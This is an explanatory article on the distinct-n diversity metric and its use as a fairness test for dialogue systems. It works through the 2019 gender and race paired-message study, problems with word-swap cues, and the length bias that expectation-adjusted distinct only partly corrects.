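# Response diversity as a fairness measure in dialogue systems

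## What distinct-n counts and what it can be used to compare

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Researchers can test whether it treats demographic groups alike by comparing how accurate its replies are or how often they insult someone, but some compare how varied the replies are. They collect each group's replies, compute a diversity score for the text in each collection, and treat a difference between the scores as a sign of unfairness. The usual score is distinct-n, which is roughly the share of words or word sequences in a collection that are not repeats. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to show that a chatbot had become less dull, and first used it to compare demographic groups in 2020.

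Most systems for open-ended conversation are either generative or retrieval-based. The survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains that generative systems compose replies that may not appear anywhere in their training text, while retrieval-based systems pick existing replies from a store. People wrote the stored replies, so they tend to be well formed, but the store is finite and sometimes nothing in it fits the conversation. *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (2019), a short review, gives Microsoft's XiaoIce and Alibaba's AliMe as commercial examples of retrieval. It also repeats the standard complaint of those years that generative systems gave short, general replies that were much alike. A retrieval system can also be monotonous if it keeps choosing the same few sentences, and its store limits how varied its replies can be. Generative systems don't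 have that limit, which made their monotony more puzzling.

### Why the likeliest reply is a dull one

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, studied sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read a message and then write a reply one word at a time. They trained some on film subtitles and others on Twitter conversations. A subtitle model's top-ranked reply was "I don't know" to each of the questions "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" On the subtitle test, four stock sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 per cent of replies. The training data alone do not explain this. "I don't know" was common for a single phrase, but it appeared in only 0.45 per cent of the subtitle sentences.

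This happens because the standard rule chooses the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, written p(T|S). Suppose that 90 per cent of people who hear the question "How old are you?" name an age, spread evenly over fifty ages, and that 5 per cent answer "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1.8 per cent, so "I don't know" is the likeliest single reply even though 95 per cent of people would answer something else. The generic reply ranks first because the specific answers split their probability among many alternatives. The model's actual scores followed the same pattern, with an average log-probability of −0.79 for "I don't know" and −1.64 for "Twenty-five", where a number closer to zero means a likelier reply.

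Training can add to the problem before the model chooses any words. In *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018) point out that the standard training loss gives every word the same weight. They argue that this makes common words too probable and rare words too improbable, and they propose weighting errors on rare words more heavily.

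Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed the rule of choice. Their criterion, maximum mutual information, favours replies that have something to do with the message. It picks the T that maximises

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T),

where p(T) is the probability of the reply whatever the message was, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. To go on with the invented figures, let "I don't know" make up 0.5 per cent of all replies to all messages and "Twenty-five" 0.01 per cent. With λ = 1 the rule amounts to comparing p(T|S) divided by p(T). That gives 5/0.5 = 10 for "I don't know" and 1.8/0.01 = 180 for "Twenty-five", so the age wins easily. By Bayes' theorem the same criterion also rewards a reply from which one could guess the message, and nobody can guess a message from "I don't know".

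Penalising probable sentences discourages dull replies, but it also discourages grammatical ones, because fluent sentences are probable too. As a result, some replies were ungrammatical. One version of the method, MMI-antiLM, therefore penalises only the opening words of a reply. Another, MMI-bidi, uses the ordinary model to generate a long list of candidates, then reorders them by how well the message can be predicted from each candidate.

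### Counting by hand

Li and colleagues used distinct-n to show that replies had become more varied. A token is one occurrence of a word. A type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs, so "the cat and the dog" has five tokens and four types. An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent tokens, so a bigram has two. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a pool of replies divided by the total number of n-grams or, in some papers, of words.

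Here are two pools of four replies each. Pool A holds "I really don't know" twice, "I don't know why" and "I don't know him". Pool B holds "The train leaves soon", "I left the keys", "My sister plays chess" and "Try the other door". Each pool has sixteen tokens. Pool A has six types: *I*, *really*, *don't*, *know*, *why* and *him*. Pool B has fourteen, because *the* occurs three times and every other word once. A bigram must fall within a single reply, so each four-word reply supplies three.

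| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 16 | 16 |
| Types | 6 | 14 |
| Distinct-1 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| Bigrams | 12 | 12 |
| Different bigrams | 6 | 12 |
| Distinct-2, divided by bigrams | 6/12 = 0.5 | 12/12 = 1 |
| Distinct-2, divided by words | 6/16 = 0.375 | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The last two rows differ only in the denominator. Li and colleagues divided by the number of words, while Nakamura and colleagues divided by the number of n-grams and reported percentages. The choice does not affect distinct-1, since a 1-gram is a word, but it does affect distinct-2. Pool B repeats no bigram, yet it scores 0.75 when the denominator is words, because four words contain only three bigrams. Dividing by n-grams makes scores easier to read, since 1 then always means that no n-gram repeats. The definition divides by n-grams unless a particular study departs from it.

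Papers also use the name distinct-n for different quantities. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a variant of the type-token ratio, the number of types divided by the number of tokens, but reports that some papers use the name for the bare count of different n-grams. The definition of a token varies too. Nakamura and colleagues counted words in English but fragments of words in Japanese, because they had no suitable way to split Japanese tweets into words, so their scores in the two languages don't measure quite the same thing. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur.

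Scores on real test sets are much lower than those of a four-reply pool. In a test on 10,000 lines of film dialogue, Nakamura and colleagues measured distinct-1 at 1.43 per cent for a standard model and only 8.68 per cent for the replies in the actual films. If their average reply lengths are in words, the film replies contain roughly 6,300 different words and the model's replies about 830, a difference that is hard to see from the percentages alone. A distinct-n score means very little without a score for human replies or a second system on the same test. A higher score is also not always better. On Japanese Twitter, one of their systems scored 16.8 per cent and the human replies 16.2, but this hardly shows that the system converses better than people do.

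In Li and colleagues' early Twitter experiments, MMI-bidi raised distinct-1 from the standard model's 0.023 to 0.051, and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. An older system, which treated replying as a kind of translation, scored higher than either, at 0.098 and 0.351. Crowdworkers then compared replies to 1,000 test messages in pairs, with five judges to a pair. They preferred MMI-bidi to the older system by 0.29 on average, and to the standard model by only 0.11. The older system therefore had the most varied wording but lost by the wider margin. Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies specific to the message, which favors MMI-bidi because it was designed to produce them, but the result still shows that wording can vary a good deal without the replies being to the point.

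### One reply, one prompt, many prompts

A distinct-n score describes a pool of text, which can be chosen in at least three ways. If the pool is a single reply, the score shows whether that reply repeats itself. If it is several replies to one prompt, the score shows whether the system varies its response to the same message. If it is one reply to each of many different prompts, the score shows whether the system adapts its wording to the message. Li and colleagues wanted to measure variety across replies to many prompts. Tests on single replies would not have caught "I don't know", because it contains no repeated word.

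A system can score well on one pool and badly on another. A hypothetical system P always answers "Any plans tonight?" with "Cooking with friends" and "How was work?" with "Long but productive". Another, Q, ignores the question and answers either prompt with "Hard to say" the first time and "No idea, sorry" the second. The table gives distinct-1 for each pool.

| | A single reply | Two replies to one prompt | First replies to both prompts |
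|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/6 = 1 |
| System Q | 3/3 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Suppose one program behaved like P towards women and like Q towards men. Women would get less variety across repeated replies to one prompt, while men would get less across replies to different prompts. Anyone who reports a gap between groups has to state which replies were pooled, because that choice can decide which group comes out behind. It also matters who would notice the gap, since a person who sends a message once and reads one answer never sees the repeated replies, whereas a person who chats all evening sees many replies to different prompts.

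Published scores show the same reversal. *DialogWAE* (2018), which introduced a dialogue model of that name, had each model it tested answer every message ten times, and reported distinct-1 both within single replies and over all ten together. On a set of everyday conversations, an older model, HRED, scored 0.935 within replies and 0.093 over the ten. DialogWAE scored 0.830 and 0.327, which is worse within replies but much better over the ten. Ten identical replies would score a tenth of the within-reply figure, and HRED's 0.093 is almost exactly a tenth of 0.935. HRED very likely did give identical replies, because the study always used the most likely next word. Replies to the same message could therefore vary only through a random component inside the model, and HRED has none.

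Recent work on large language models has the same ambiguity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts a group of studies by the kind of variety they measured. In one entry, alignment training, which steers a model towards behaviour people want, reduced the variety between repeated replies to a question but increased the number of viewpoints in each reply. Those models could accurately be described as either less diverse or more diverse, depending on which kind of variety was meant.

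Dhingra also describes how the old problem has changed. Few people would complain today that a chatbot answers everything with "I don't know", but repeated samples from one model converge on the same ideas, and separately trained models converge on similar ones. The link between low variety and poor replies has also weakened. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Averaged over 15 tasks, the raw models had the most varied outputs and the fully trained ones the least. Yet on news summaries, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' output in 83 to 95 per cent of comparisons, up from 26 to 48 per cent for the raw models.

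### Which group, and in what relation to the text

"Replies for women" is ambiguous too. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguish between speaking to, about and as someone. In a dialogue system, these correspond to the user's group, the group being described and the group the system imitates.

The user group consists of the people the system talks to. ChatGPT can store a user's first name, so in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) sent it identical requests under different names and compared the answers. One request was for projects in "ECE", which can mean a field of education or of engineering, and the mix of educational and engineering projects shifted with the name. When the researchers changed "5" in the request to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. Results from a single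 prompt are weak evidence of how a system treats its users.

The described group is the people the system talks about. If one user asks for a short biography of a female surgeon and then one of a male surgeon, the described group changes while the user stays the same. The imitated group is the people the system is told to speak as, such as a retired woman and then a retired man.

These relations can occur together in one conversation. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user named Lakisha who is writing a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha belongs to the user group and Emily to the described group, and the system is in a sense imitating Lakisha too, because the letter will go out under her name. Still, the relations differ in how they show up in language. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the gender of the person a text is about. It was right 70 per cent of the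 time on that task and 68 per cent on the gender of the speaker, but only 44 per cent on the gender of the person addressed. Researchers who study how a system portrays women may therefore learn little about how it talks to them.

### Parity and two kinds of harm

Parity requires a measure to have the same value for both groups. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) allows a small tolerance ε, so that |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε for groups G and G′, where M is the chosen statistic. The survey calls the choice of M subjective and contextual, and most of the difficulty lies in justifying that choice. Few people will ask why accuracy should be equal across groups, but using distinct-2 requires explaining why groups are owed equal variety.

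Explanations of why a gap in response diversity is unfair usually appeal to a harm. When the gap is between user groups, the natural candidate is a quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, as when speech recognition fails more often for some speakers. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists extra labour and the loss of the service's benefits among the consequences for the people the system fails. Applying this to response diversity requires a reason to think that less varied replies are worse. Eloundou and colleagues measured quality more directly, using properties such as accuracy and clarity, and found no statistically significant difference by the gender or race that a user's name suggested.

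A representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed, for example by stereotyping or erasure. When responses about one group are less diverse than responses about another, the natural objection is that this is a representational harm, which can affect people who never use the system. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often leaving the term under-specified and using "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the effect in the world. They reserve it for the effect, which they define as the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. By that definition, distinct-n measures only the system's behaviour, and whether uniform text entrenches such a hierarchy is a separate empirical question.

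## The study that made diversity a test of fairness

*Does Gender Matter?* (Liu, Dacon and colleagues, 2019) turned distinct-n into a test of fairness. Dialogue systems learn from human conversations, so the researchers expected them to pick up human prejudices. They looked for prejudice by comparing replies on diversity, politeness, sentiment and the use of certain loaded words. The final version, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in December 2020, added a statistical test.

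### Paired messages

The method takes a real message, swaps only the words that signal a group, and gives both versions, called a parallel context pair, to the same model. One message began "Hahaha, he has a really cute laugh". A popular model replied that he was the sweetest, but when "she" replaced "he", the reply called her "kinda evil". Pairing rules out differences in topic, which could explain different replies if the model were given messages that people had written separately about men and women.

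Let D be the dialogue model, C_A and C_B the two versions of a message, and M a measure that gives a reply a score. The model is fair on that measure if the expected scores are equal:

E[M(D(C_A))] = E[M(D(C_B))].

In practice one averages the scores over many pairs and asks whether the averages differ by more than chance would allow. The first version of the study set a threshold for the difference, while the final version uses a Z-test. In its usual form, this test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

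Z = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n),

where n is the number of replies per group and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores. If Z is more than about 2 away from zero, the p-value is below 0.05, so chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty.

On politeness, the test worked as intended. One of the models replied offensively to 36.8 per cent of messages in their male version and 40.1 per cent in their female version. With 300,000 replies on each side, the standard error of the gap is about 0.13 percentage points. The gap is about 27 standard errors, too large to attribute plausibly to chance.

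Liu and colleagues tested a generative model and a retrieval model, both trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges of one message and one reply. The generative model was a sequence-to-sequence network, like those that Li and colleagues had studied. The retrieval model used part of a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to find the best match for a message among 500,000 replies drawn at random from the training data. From a second Twitter collection, the researchers built 300,000 pairs of test messages for gender and 300,000 for race. Each pool of replies holds one reply to each of 300,000 messages, so its score measures variety across replies to different messages.

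### Four gaps in one direction

The diversity score is the average of distinct-1 and distinct-2, both divided by the number of words. The table gives all four comparisons as percentages. The last column shows how far the second group's score falls below the first group's, as a share of the first group's score.

| Comparison | Model | First group | Second group | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female | Generative | 0.193 | 0.190 | 1.6% |
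| Male / female | Retrieval | 3.183 | 2.424 | 23.9% |
| White / Black | Generative | 0.232 | 0.221 | 4.7% |
| White / Black | Retrieval | 4.927 | 4.301 | 12.7% |

The gaps are all in the same direction but differ greatly in size. If replies averaged ten words in every pool, there would be 3 million words per group. The generative model would then have used about 5,790 different n-grams in the male pool and 5,700 in the female pool, averaging the counts for single words and bigrams. The retrieval model would have used about 95,500 and 72,700. The retrieval model scores higher throughout because people wrote its replies. Since it drew on the same 500,000 candidates for both groups, its gaps can only come from which candidates it picked, including their length.

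The other three measures show the same pattern. The generative model gave negative replies to 0.71 per cent of male messages and 1.15 per cent of female ones, and used 0.034 family-related words per reply for men against 0.053 for women. The retrieval model replied offensively to 12.4 per cent of the "white" messages and 16.4 per cent of the "Black" ones. Calling these differences unfair takes little argument, since hardly anyone wants to be insulted, but calling a difference in diversity unfair takes more.

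### From dull replies to worse-served users

Liu and colleagues make their argument in only a few lines. They begin with "Dull and generic responses make users boring", evidently meaning "bored", and add that diverse responses make a conversation more human-like and engaging. They conclude that if the diversity of responses differs between groups, "user experience of a part of users will be impacted".

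The slip does no damage, but the argument needs more than it states. Laid out in full, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Dull, generic replies bore the people who receive them.
2. A pool with a lower distinct-n score contains more dull, generic replies.
3. The model's pool for group B has a lower score than its pool for group A.
4. The people who receive the replies in group B's pool are the members of group B.
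5. So members of group B have a worse experience.

The experiment provides evidence only for the third step of the argument. The researchers cite a survey of dialogue systems for the link between diversity and quality, and they do not ask any users whether they were bored. The second step is doubtful because distinct-n measures repetition across a pool of 300,000 replies, which no user reads. A person who gets one reply from the pool may well be bored, but not because someone else got the same one. The argument also does not depend on the size of the shortfall, so it would apply equally to one of 24 per cent and to one of 1.6 per cent, which a user could hardly notice.

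The swapped words show that the fourth step is false for most of the gender pairs. The third step also has a problem, because the score does not fit the study's own definition of fairness.

### One score for 300,000 replies

The definition requires a measure M that scores each reply. Offensiveness meets this requirement because a classifier can rate replies one at a time. But the study computes distinct-n over a whole pool of replies, so there are no scores for individual replies to average.

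The published distinct-n figures cannot be averages of scores computed within each reply. A reply that consists of one word repeated ten times still contains one distinct word and one distinct bigram, so it scores 10 per cent. For an average as low as 0.193 per cent, the replies would have to be more than 500 words long, which is far too long for replies to tweets. Within-reply scores would also fail to detect stock replies such as "I don't know", which were what worried the researchers.

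The experiment therefore yields one diversity score per group, with no spread of individual scores from which to calculate a standard error. In the final version's tables, the diversity rows have a dash where the other measures have Z and p, so the only evidence on diversity is the two groups' scores. The accompanying text describes all the p-values as far below 0.05, which can only be true of the other measures.

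In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the gaps demonstrated unfairness for both gender and race. In the final version, they say only that the gender gap "may be unfair", but still treat the race gap as a demonstration of unfairness. They report no significance test for either result, and the largest of the four gaps is a gender gap.

A permutation test would have suited the design. For each pair, it randomly assigns one reply to the male pool and the other to the female pool, then computes both pools' scores and the gap between them. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a gap arises by chance. If the real gap exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test would not show what caused the gap, which a difference in reply length alone could produce.

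### What the gender words change

Changing "he" to "she" in a message changes the person under discussion, but the sender may still be a man or a woman. In the terms of Dinan and colleagues, the test varies the group being spoken about, not the group being spoken to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) built their test messages in the same way for *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, a follow-up with the same first author, and they state that their work concerns speaking about people. The 2019 study nevertheless describes women as receiving the worse replies, and its argument about bored users depends on that reading.

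Some of the word pairs, such as *boyfriend–girlfriend* and *husband–wife*, can label a message with the opposite of its sender's likely gender. A message that begins "my girlfriend" counts as female, but its sender is more likely to be a man than the sender of one that begins "my boyfriend". If the model gives dull replies to such messages, the user who receives them is probably male. A few pairs, such as *sir–madam*, change the gender of the addressee, which in a chat with a bot is the bot.

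The swap also garbles some sentences. The list contains *he–she* and *his–her* but lacks "him" and "himself", so it would turn "he said I could call him" into "she said I could call him", which seems to involve two people. The reverse swap turns "her" into "his" even where "him" is needed. One pair that Liu, Wang and colleagues print has "get with her" in the version about a girl and "get with his" in the version about a boy. The male version is the faulty one here, so the errors need not all count against women.

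Researchers who use the same method to produce training data have repeatedly run into these problems. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) criticises dictionary swaps for producing incoherent grammar and missing any word not in the dictionary. *FairFlow* (2024) gives an example in which a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" becomes "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list from 2019 contains both pairs. It also contains *manager–manageress* and *hunter–huntress*, in which the female word is much rarer than the male one, so a model may respond to its rarity.

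*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a manual check of 500 sentences produced by its own dictionary swaps. It found 22 incorrect, or 4.4 per cent, mostly because of pronouns. If the rate was similar here, damaged sentences could perhaps account for a shortfall of 1.6 per cent, but hardly for one of 24 per cent.

### What the race words change

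The race pairs instead replace standard English words with words that the researchers took from African American English, such as *this–dis*, *the–da*, *what's up–wazzup* and *very good–supafly*. This changes how the sender seems to talk but not what the message is about, so it comes closer to testing how the system treats its users, as the argument about boredom requires. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) defends the choice on similar grounds, suggesting that the type of language can be a more realistic signal in conversation than words that describe someone's race.

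A dialect is more than a list of words, a point that Jamell Dacon, the second author of the 2019 study, later made himself. In *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis*, Dacon (2022) notes that not all African Americans speak African American English and that not all its speakers are African American. The dialect also has its own grammar, including a habitual "be" that marks what someone regularly does rather than what they are doing now. One of the 2019 study's examples, "what is with dis music during the downtime", swaps "this" for "dis" in an otherwise standard sentence. Probably few speakers of any dialect would write that.

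Some entries in the list are odd. It pairs "mo" with "friend" and puts the slang "po po" in the standard column, with "police" as its African American equivalent. The measure of unpleasant words is also flawed, because it could make a model that answers in the user's own style appear hostile. "Sick" and "ill" are in the race list as words for "cool", but the final version also counts both as unpleasant in a reply. It counts "ass" as well, which Dacon describes as often just an emphatic in African American English, as in "a long ass day".

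Newer evidence suggests that the syntax of African American English affects language models more than its vocabulary does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models tested favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English, and that syntactic features triggered this preference most strongly. These models are much larger than the two from 2019, and the study measured preference for a dialect, not diversity, but a test that swaps only words may still miss the features that affect models most.

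A single cue is also a weak basis for conclusions about a race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled the user's race through first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. For each cue, they recorded how the answers shifted from those given with no cue, then correlated the shifts. Black and white versions of the same cue produced nearly identical shifts, with an average correlation of 0.98, while different kinds of cue for the same group correlated much less, at 0.66. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at 0.49. In some cases, the choice of cue reversed which group did better. The answers were numbers or a yes or no, so the study did not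 test variation in wording, but its results make it risky to treat a gap between "this" and "dis" as a gap between white and Black users.

A third version of each message, with "teh" in place of "the", would have helped. If it lowered diversity as much as "da" did, the models would be reacting to unusual spelling. That would be a different finding, though still bad for people who spell that way.

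### What the study still establishes

Swapping the words changed both models' replies, and in all four comparisons the pool of replies for women or for African American English had the lower diversity score. The retrieval model's results are more convincing. It always picks the best match, so the same message gets the same reply, and a shortfall of 24 or 13 per cent over 300,000 messages is very unlikely to vanish with another sample of similar messages. The generative model's gender gap is small enough that it might not appear in another sample.

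The study's wider claim, that dialogue models trained on Twitter treat groups unequally, doesn't depend on its diversity results. The results on offensive replies support that claim better, because each reply has its own score and the harm is easier to see. But here too, the gender result concerns messages about women, regardless of who sends them.

### What later researchers did with the measure

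Later work on fairness in dialogue adopted the paired messages more readily than the diversity score. Liu and colleagues test ways of removing bias at the end of their paper's final version, but report no diversity result for them. In their follow-up, Liu, Wang and colleagues keep offensiveness, sentiment, career words and family words as tests of fairness. They treat variety as something that a method for removing bias should preserve, and move distinct-1 and distinct-2 to a separate evaluation of quality, with one score per model and no separate scores by gender. They also describe the earlier study's measures as politeness, sentiment and biased words, leaving out diversity.

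Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, come closest to giving a reason for dropping diversity as a measure. They list it among the measures of the earlier work, then say that they focus on those "more aligned with normative definitions of harm", such as offensiveness. They do not argue that unequal diversity is harmless. Their own tests cover offensive replies, agreement with offensive statements, associations with occupations and assumptions about gender.

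*Societal Biases in Language Generation*, a survey by Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), identifies diversity as something that can confound measurements of bias. The researchers generated text with several methods of choosing the next word and scored it on existing measures of bias. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable sequences, produced the least diverse text and also appeared the least biased on three of the measures. None of the measures took diversity into account, and a model that produces much the same text for everyone has few opportunities to produce something prejudiced. On this view, researchers should record diversity to interpret other results, whether or not a gap in it is unfair.

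Other researchers changed both how they signal a group and how they score fairness. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *More than Minorities and Majorities*, compare more than two groups at once by measuring the probability a dialogue model assigns to the same sentence with different group names in it. Unlike the 2019 gender pairs, the test by Eloundou and colleagues changes who is speaking, by varying the user's name.

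In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) treat more variation in the answers a group receives, rather than less, as the sign of unfairness. They had one language model rephrase questions as if members of different groups had asked them, and had a second model answer them. Their measure, sensitivity, is the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer is always the same and rises as answers become less predictable. When the task was to predict a person's income range, questions in the style assigned to Black women had the highest sensitivity, at 0.28, and the lowest accuracy, at 0.60. For white women the figures were 0.04 and 0.70. One remedy they propose is to ask the question in several ways and take the majority answer, which deliberately reduces variety.

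The two studies do not contradict each other, because Zhong and colleagues measure entropy over answers, while the 2019 study measures distinct-n over a pool of chat responses. An income prediction is either right or wrong, so a model that varies its answer must be wrong some of the time, whereas a casual message has many good replies. But Zhong and colleagues also treat variation as a disadvantage in open-ended text about people, which has no correct answer. Black women again have the highest sensitivity there, at 0.69 compared with 0.36 for white women. By the 2019 study's reasoning, extra variety in open-ended text would be an advantage.

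## How a gap can arise without any difference in variety

A system can choose its words in the same way for two groups and still get a lower diversity score for one of them. The simplest cause is that its replies to that group are longer. Distinct-1 is the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Every added word increases the total, but only a word that has not occurred before increases the number of types. As a text gets longer, more of the added words are repeats, so distinct-1 falls.

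### A problem older than chatbots

The ratio comes from research on human language, where many credit it to Templin's work of 1957. The linguist Treffers-Daller thinks that Johnson probably introduced it earlier, in 1939 and 1944. As Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, recount, psycholinguists used it to assess children with communication disorders and found that it dropped as a child said more. A talkative child could therefore score below a quiet one who knew the same words. (The first author, Siyang Liu, is not the Liu of the 2019 fairness study.)

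The ratio of different words to total words drops sharply as text gets longer. In *Beware of Words*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 126 short essays, which together contained 52,778 words and 4,551 different ones, a ratio of 0.086. The essays averaged about 419 words, and a single essay of that length with the same ratio would contain only about 36 different words, which is implausibly few. The ratio is so low because the essays were pooled.

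Length also distorts diversity scores when they are used to choose training data. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reproduced a method that selects a model's more diverse stories as training examples. Without a length control, the selected stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. When they allowed a difference of at most five words, the average difference was about one word. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that the same bias toward shorter text puts models trained to follow instructions at a disadvantage, because that training tends to make answers longer. A comparison between groups is biased in the same way whenever a system writes longer responses to one group.

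### Dividing by the number of types to expect

In expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), Liu, Sabour and colleagues keep the number of types but divide it by the number expected in a text of that length. Let V be the vocabulary size and C the number of tokens, and suppose that every token is equally likely to be any word in the vocabulary. The expected number of types then follows in four steps.

1. The chance that one token is not a particular word, say "train", is (V − 1)/V.
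2. The chance that none of the C tokens is "train" is ((V − 1)/V)^C.
3. The chance that "train" occurs at least once is therefore 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C.
4. The same holds for each of the V words, so the expected number of types is V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

With N for the number of types actually found, the score is

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

The formula is easy to check on a vocabulary of two words, *a* and *b*, and a text of two tokens. The four possible texts, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, have one, two, two and one types, an average of 1.5. The formula gives 2 × [1 − (1/2)²] = 1.5.

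Suppose a system draws every word, for both groups, from the same vocabulary of 30,522 equally likely words. It writes 1,000 replies to each group, averaging nine words for the first group and twelve for the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 9 | 12 |
| Tokens | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Expected types | 7,794 | 9,922 |
| Expected distinct-1 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| EAD | about 1 | about 1 |

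Distinct-1 is 4.5 per cent lower for the second group, although the system's responses to the two groups differ only in length. EAD removes the gap.

The gap also grows with the number of replies. With 300,000 replies per group, as in the 2019 study, each pool would contain almost every word in the vocabulary. Both groups would then have the same number of types but different numbers of tokens, so the second group's score would be 25 per cent lower. In real language, rare words keep turning up, so the gap would be smaller, but even a very large test would not remove the bias.

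### How much length could explain in the 2019 study

The fairness tables in the study's final version do not give reply lengths, so readers cannot check directly whether length explains the gaps, but they can estimate how large the length differences would need to be. Guiraud's index, an old correction for length, divides the number of types by the square root of the number of tokens, which assumes that a text's vocabulary grows with the square root of its length. On that rough assumption, replies about 3 per cent longer for women would produce the generative model's whole gender gap, and replies about 10 per cent longer would produce its race gap. The retrieval model's replies would need to be 31 per cent longer to produce its race gap and 72 per cent longer to produce its gender gap.

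These figures are probably too low. Half of the study's score is distinct-2, and new bigrams keep appearing for longer than new words do. The study also divided the bigram count by the number of words, which slightly raises the score for longer replies because they contain more bigrams per word (a nine-word reply has eight bigrams, and a twelve-word reply has eleven). Even so, a length difference of a few per cent would not be surprising, so the generative model's gender gap may have nothing to do with variety. Length is unlikely to fully explain the retrieval model's gender gap.

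### Where the correction fails

In real text, some words are much more common than others. Liu, Sabour and colleagues knew this, but finding the true expected number of distinct words requires the probability that each word never appears in a set of replies, which is hard to calculate and differs between kinds of text. They instead treated all words as equally likely, which gives the highest possible expected number, and assumed that the true expectation rises roughly in proportion to it.

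Correcting for length with EAD does not always remove a false gap. Suppose the vocabulary still has 30,522 words, but 100 common words make up half of all tokens, roughly as in English, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest. Distinct-1 is then about 0.476 for the nine-word replies and 0.462 for the twelve-word replies, a shortfall of 2.9 per cent for the group with longer replies. EAD is about 0.549 and 0.559, so the correction replaces that false gap with a smaller one in the opposite direction, putting the group with shorter replies 1.7 per cent behind.

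The correction becomes even less accurate in very large pools. Once C is many times larger than V, the expected number of types levels off at V. EAD then equals N/V, which is just the count of types rescaled, and a group gets a higher count just by receiving longer replies. At ten words per reply, the pools of the 2019 study would each hold about 3 million tokens, nearly a hundred times the usual value of V. Applying EAD to them would probably replace a bias against longer replies with a bias in their favour.

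EAD does not help with bigrams either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) extends it to n-grams by raising the vocabulary size to the power n. For bigrams, that gives about 930 million possible pairs, nearly all of which no one would ever write. If 3 million bigrams were drawn uniformly at random from these, fewer than 0.2 per cent would be repeats. The expected number of types is therefore almost equal to the number of tokens, so the adjusted score is almost the same as ordinary distinct-2.

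The choice of V matters too. Liu, Sabour and colleagues say that it makes little difference once V exceeds about 30,000, and they suggest 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. That advice is good enough for comparing systems that are far apart, but not for finding a gap of a few per cent between groups. In the first example, where the true vocabulary is 30,522, EAD with V set to 100,000 only reduces the gap from 4.5 to 3.1 per cent.

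### What the evidence for EAD supports

To test EAD, Liu, Sabour and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences of a fixed length and compared the scores at different lengths. Distinct-1 fell steeply as the sentences got longer, while EAD stayed about level. Some of the sentences came from an artificial distribution that gives nearly all of the 30,522 words the same probability. EAD assumes equal probabilities, so it had to stay level on those sentences. EAD also stayed roughly level on real dialogue, which is better evidence, but each set contained some tens of thousands of tokens, about as many as there are words in the vocabulary, and the correction works best at that size.

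EAD can change a comparison between real systems. On a collection of everyday conversations, two dialogue systems both scored 2.35 per cent on distinct-1, with replies averaging 8.67 and 9.93 words. Over the roughly 5,800 test messages, the first system used about 1,180 different words and the second about 1,350. Their EAD scores were 4.80 and 5.23. EAD also agreed somewhat better than distinct-1 with people's ratings of diversity.

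The paper contradicts itself about when the correction is needed. It first shows that distinct-1 drops sharply with length on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. It later says that the score stays stable on large open-domain sources "such as OpenSubtitles and Reddit", so researchers can use it directly for models trained on them. But its appendix lists Reddit among the collections on which the score declines. If these results are right, the advice is wrong, and nothing in how distinct-1 is calculated would exempt film subtitles. It is safer for researchers to measure how length affects the score on their own systems' replies.

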